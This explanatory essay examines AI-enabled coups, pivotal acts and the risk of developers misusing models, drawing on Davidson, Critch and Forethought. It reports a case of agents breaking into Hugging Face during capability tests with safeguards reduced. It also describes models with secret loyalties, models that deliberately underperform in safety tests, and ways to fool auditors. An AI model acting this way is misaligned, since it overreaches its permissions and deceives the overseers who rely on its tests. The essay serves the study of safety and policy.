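Past coups offer only indirect evidence. The evidence that foreign military training causes coups is weak. The finding that armies with more tanks attempt fewer coups may reflect plotters' uncertainty about who will join in, which robots that all obeyed one person would remove.

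### Objections to the coup argument

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups, since they also make dangerous things. Davidson answered that they would need soldiers to use the weapons, and soldiers are committed to the law. Several rival manufacturers would also have to collude. Both obstacles could disappear if robots replaced soldiers and one developer's AI designed every weapon. Forethought recommends that governments buy from several suppliers, which can prevent one developer's AI from designing every weapon.

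Davidson accepts that a coup by a company would be technically difficult. A secret loyalty would have to survive tests that nobody has invented yet, and someone might find it years later in a stored copy of the model. The company's main model would probably not fly the drones itself, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that the company could control, while contractors and military security staff looked for faults. A head of state has less to hide, because he can argue openly that the army's AI ought to obey him. On this reasoning, the government that buys the AI may be more dangerous than its developer.

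Filan suggested another reason for a company to hold back. A company that can train an AI to hide a loyalty knows that AIs can do this, so it should worry that its own AI is hiding one. Davidson replied that the company could keep its best tests to itself and train the AI to pass only the weaker tests that outsiders use. He agreed, though, that a coup would probably mean putting AI into the army faster than a cautious company would like. The fear of losing control should therefore restrain careful companies but do little to restrain careless ones.

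Another objection is that employees would soon leak a coup plan to the press if their company asked them to keep it secret. This objection is strong as long as developers need many human researchers, but weak if AI takes over most of the researchers' work.

Readers raised different doubts in comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that announced the report. One pointed out that leaders who feared a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Governments have used emergencies as pretexts before, so any remedy that gives officials more control carries a real risk of this.

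Another commenter argued that a human dictator might be less bad than an AI that seizes power for itself, and that a coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between companies. Someone replied that a coup would be an especially dangerous time to find out whether the AI could be trusted, because the plotters would have to give it power while most humans opposed them, and so would have few people to keep it in check. The same person conceded that anyone proposing a safeguard against coups should check that it doesn't make an AI takeover more likely.

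When asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He based it on a couple of imagined steps, each with a chance of about 40%. Two such steps would give 16%, and he thought the total might be higher still if it included coups by both companies and presidents. The figure reflects how seriously he takes the risk and isn't based on a count of past cases.

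### Planning a drastic act for good reasons

A developer's leaders might also plan drastic action because they believe it would save the world. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have argued that the first laboratory to build a very powerful AI it can control should use it to shut down all other laboratories by force, for example by hacking their computers or destroying their chips. They call this a pivotal act. It would usually be unlawful, so it counts as misuse even if the motive is good.

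In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that a laboratory with such a plan would do harm long before carrying it out. It would have to hire people comfortable with hostility toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As the team grew, members would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they got the technology, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Meanwhile, competitors would hear of the plan from former staff, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder and take more risks.

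If Critch is right, preparing to shut down rivals can cause harm even if a laboratory never does it. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of being first, and shutting down its rivals would then cut the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points. On average, the plan reduces the risk by one point. If news of the plan makes rivals careless enough to add two points, the overall risk rises by one point.

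Critch's alternative is for laboratories to demonstrate alarming abilities to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. One commenter objected that this is hopeless, because governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, despite alarming demonstrations and many ideas for rules. In the example, if cooperation would cut the risk by only a tenth of a point and rivals' reactions added half a point, the secretive laboratory would still do better.

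Critch replied that the commenter was ignoring the fear and panic that the intention would cause along the way. The commenter said he had allowed for this and still thought acting alone was far more likely to succeed. They disagree about how strongly rivals would react, and neither measured it. The statistical studies of arms races suggest that rivals' reactions can be dangerous, but the rivals in those studies were states that already saw each other as threats.

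Another commenter asked what the laboratory would do the day after it destroyed everyone's chips. Governments would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the factories. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to hold off the world's armies and in effect become a government. A pivotal act of this kind is hard to distinguish from the coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

Critch thinks humanity should have ways of shutting down out-of-control AI, such as devices that disable computer hardware with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI laboratories building them. The Bay of Pigs gives some support for separating the roles, since the CIA officers who judged the exiles' chances were also running the operation. Critch also wrote in 2022 that the leading laboratories did not seem to favour pivotal acts, though a laboratory that did favour one would have good reason to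 keep quiet.

### AI developers and earlier builders

Earlier builders differed from one another in ways that affected how easily they, or people who worked for them, could misuse what they had built. AI developers resemble different builders in different respects:

| Feature | Earlier case most like an AI developer | Earlier case least like one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of use once built | A police database | The landing in Cuba |
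| Number of people who must cooperate | Anthrax spores in a laboratory | Mobilisation in 1914 |
| Whether a unit's standing depends on use | A police interception team | A nuclear arsenal |
| Whether the capability expires | The Cuban exile force | Stocks of poison gas |
| Outside checks | SWAT teams | Civil nuclear programmes |
| Visibility to rivals | The hidden Soviet germ-weapons programme | Armies mobilising at a border |

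The cost model fits AI well when the misuse is small. Training is very expensive. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Once a model is trained, answering one more request costs very little. An executive who wants to read employees' messages or break into a critic's computer is like a police officer with a database, because the expensive part is already done. The comparison doesn't hold for a coup, which might require an enormous number of copies of the model. Those copies would use computing power that the company could otherwise sell, and the plotters could lose their freedom if they failed.

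Anticipation, where someone builds a capability because they already plan to use it, is less of a problem for AI developers than for armies. Customers pay for the training, so nobody needs a harmful purpose to justify it. A company that sells programming help would build its model whether or not an executive planned to misuse it. But some of the problem remains, because people who want power may also want to run AI companies.

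### Who has to agree

Forethought reported in 2025 that employees of AI developers could use model versions that had few safeguards. In this respect, a developer was like a laboratory that keeps anthrax, where one person with access and skill could cause a disaster.

Suppose ten people can use such a model, and each has a 1% chance per year of deciding to misuse it. If any of them can act alone, there are 50 chances for something to go wrong in five years, so the risk is

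1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Now suppose the model works only when two people approve, so two of the ten must decide to misuse it in the same year. The chance of this in any one year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.43%,

which adds up to about 2% over five years.

The second calculation assumes that the ten people decide independently, so one person's decision to misuse the model doesn't make anyone else's more likely. It also assumes that willingness lasts only a year. If people who become willing stay willing, two of them can find each other later, and the five-year risk is about 8%.

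Two colleagues may not be independent, because they may share a grievance or a political cause, or the second may approve requests without reading them. A would-be misuser can also recruit. If he can approach all nine colleagues and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, the five-year risk rises from 2% to about 27%. But if the first colleague to refuse reports him, he gets only one attempt, and the risk is about 6.5%. The protection comes largely from people's readiness to report one another, so the legal protection Forethought recommends for whistleblowers is as important as the two-approval rule.

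A chief executive may be able to choose the second approver or dismiss one who refuses, so Forethought says security has to work against even the most senior insiders. It suggests dividing a model's development between separate teams and having several people review the code.

An AI model trained to refuse may be a useful check if it gives the second approval, but its copies are alike, so an argument that gets past one will probably get past the rest. Davidson suggests using AI from two companies, with one system controlling a robot and the other able to switch it off. These systems would be more independent than two copies of the same model, although companies that train on similar data may produce models with similar faults.

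Giving fewer people access makes small-scale misuse less likely but may make large-scale misuse easier. If only two people could use the model, each acting alone, the five-year risk would be about 10% instead of 39%. But there might be nobody else who could notice what those two were doing, and they would have the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

### Pressure to use it, and to use it soon

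An AI developer depends on people using its models, as an interception team depends on having phones to intercept. Because unused models earn nothing, developers always have a reason to find more customers and more uses, and some have loosened their rules for military customers. Developers may also gain from telling the public that a dangerous rival is close behind, as armed services do in Van Evera's account.

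The pressure to sell models mainly gives outsiders and governments more opportunities to misuse them. It gives a developer's leaders no commercial reason to attempt a coup, and a company caught hacking its customers would lose them. The comparison with a police unit looking for work therefore fits the sale of models well but fits seizures of power poorly.

A company can store a trained model cheaply for years without it deteriorating as the Cuban exile force did, and could delete it without anything like the disposal problem Kennedy faced. But the company's lead does expire. Someone whose plan depends on having much better AI than everybody else must act before the others catch up, much as Bissell wanted to land the exiles before Castro's jets arrived. An ability to break into computers also loses value as defenders repair the flaws it depends on.

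This pressure depends on how long leads last. If rivals are a few months behind, a plotter probably wouldn't have enough time to put AI loyal to them into an army. Forethought worries about longer leads. AI that speeds up AI research could put one company far ahead, and a government that merged all the country's AI projects might have no domestic rival for years. A plotter would then be in less of a hurry but more likely to succeed.

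### Who can see and who can object

Outside checks on civil nuclear programmes worked best when foreign suppliers could see what a country was doing and withhold something it needed. AI developers also depend on others, such as chip makers and data centre owners. But in 2025, as Forethought observed, developers did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. OpenAI has since agreed to admit outside evaluators, but it can withhold material from them. These evaluators are less like nuclear suppliers than like a judge who approves a search warrant without ruling on whether a SWAT team should carry it out.

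Governments are poorly placed to check AI developers because they are also customers, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department showed. A government can restrain a company's leaders, and a company can sometimes restrain a government, but neither check helps much if both want the same thing. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and a large number of employees to have information about the most powerful systems.

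Rivals can learn some of what a developer has by testing its public models and from staff who move between companies. Filan thought that outsiders would have heard by now if a leading company had abandoned the basic design that its rivals use. Internal models are harder to observe. A secretly loyal one might deliberately perform badly in safety tests so that auditors underestimate it.

This secrecy makes deterrence a poor guide. A missile can deter an attack only if the opponent knows about it, so a hidden AI capability deters nobody, and rivals can't prepare for it. But what rivals do see may frighten them into racing, as Critch expects. The studies of arms races and nuclear weapons examined governments whose forces other governments could at least roughly count, so their findings apply only loosely to AI developers.

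### Useful and harmful abilities together

Most of the earlier capabilities had a definite purpose, and the builder could have gone without them without losing much else. An American police force, for example, can return its grenade launchers and keep its radios. An AI developer often can't separate capabilities this way, because a general model gains harmful abilities along with useful ones, so avoiding the harmful ones may mean giving up the useful ones too.

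Some harmful abilities develop without anyone trying to create them. Davidson described an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, who had AI post in an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. As he remembered it, the AI did about as well as the most persuasive human contributors. This surprised him because he had not thought developers were training their models to persuade. The evidence is weak because he was speaking from memory and the researchers were not expected to publish the study after breaking the forum's rules.

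He expected skill at political strategy to come later, because it is hard to give a model clear feedback on which plans would have worked. Developers might have to design special training for it. If so, they could leave that training out and still sell a model that writes programs. How much a developer gives up by not building an ability therefore depends on the ability, and a developer that says it had no choice should be able to show that the ability developed along with the model's other abilities.

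Suppose a general model would be worth 100 to its users and would cause 30 worth of harm through misuse, a net gain of 70. Restrictions might reduce its usefulness to 85 and the harm to 10, for a slightly better net gain of 75. Not building it gives zero. If the harm would be 150, and restrictions could reduce it only to 100, not building the model would be the best choice, even though everyone would lose a useful tool. A model's benefits therefore raise the amount of harm needed to justify not building it, but a large enough harm would still justify that choice.

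Developers often argue that someone else would build the same thing. That may be true of models that help criminals, in which case holding back only delays both the benefit and the harm. The argument is weaker for coups, because a coup needs an advantage over everyone else. A developer that gets far ahead of its rivals creates a danger that would not exist if they all advanced at the same pace.

Civil nuclear programmes are the closest of the earlier cases to AI development, because a country could not generate nuclear power without some of the skills needed to build a bomb. But building the bomb would still take years of conspicuous work, whereas someone may be able to misuse an AI model just by changing what they ask it to do.

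### Building for defence

The strongest reason to build a dangerous capability is that attackers will eventually have it too. Forethought recommends giving AI with powerful hacking skills first to the people who protect AI companies, armed forces and other critical systems, and sharing it more widely once they have fixed the vulnerabilities.

The benefit depends on how much of a head start defenders get and how fast they repair flaws. Suppose the AI can find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders can repair 150 a month. With a six-month head start, they repair 900, and attackers who then get the same AI find only the remaining 100. With two months, they repair 300, leaving 700. If the developer releases the AI with no head start, or someone steals it on the first day, building it may have helped attackers more than defenders.

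Defensive work can also be a cover for attack, because a list of flaws to repair is also a list of ways to break in. Forethought wants several people to watch even defensive work, in case someone exploits the flaws instead of repairing them. It also warns against leaving such a capability with a single group, however trustworthy. Sharing it among several independent bodies is better because they can watch one another, and this doesn't require giving it to terrorists or hostile states.

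Some uses of AI are almost purely defensive, like the fortifications in Van Evera's argument. One example is software that repairs flaws automatically without revealing anything about them to the person running it. A developer that wants to build for defence could sell the repairs and restrict access to the model that finds the flaws. That would remove much of the risk of misuse by customers, but none of the risk of misuse by the developer's own staff.

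### Building dangerous abilities for tests

Developers also have reasons to bring out dangerous abilities on purpose. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to design a weapon, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could. Forethought wants companies and outside auditors to test models for skill in weapons research so that governments know when to increase oversight.

Tests for secret loyalties need dangerous models too. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and they find nothing. If their method catches 90% of secret loyalties and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. To find out how many their method catches, they have to train some models with secret loyalties and test it on them. Even then, the auditors may do worse against a company that has spent a year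 learning how to fool them.

Research on secretly loyal models looks much like the misuse it is meant to prevent, because an employee who asks an AI to help train one could be preparing a test or a coup. Forethought suggests that the AI should help only if several people approve, or that the company should record all such requests and check them against each person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would get the closest scrutiny because they are the most likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else could detect.

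The tests can also go wrong without any bad intent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking skills with safeguards reduced. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* asked why companies should ever train a complete model without safeguards if they could build in good values throughout training. Someone replied that this might be possible. A company could make an unsafeguarded version for a particular test and delete it afterwards, so that fewer people could use it, and for less time.
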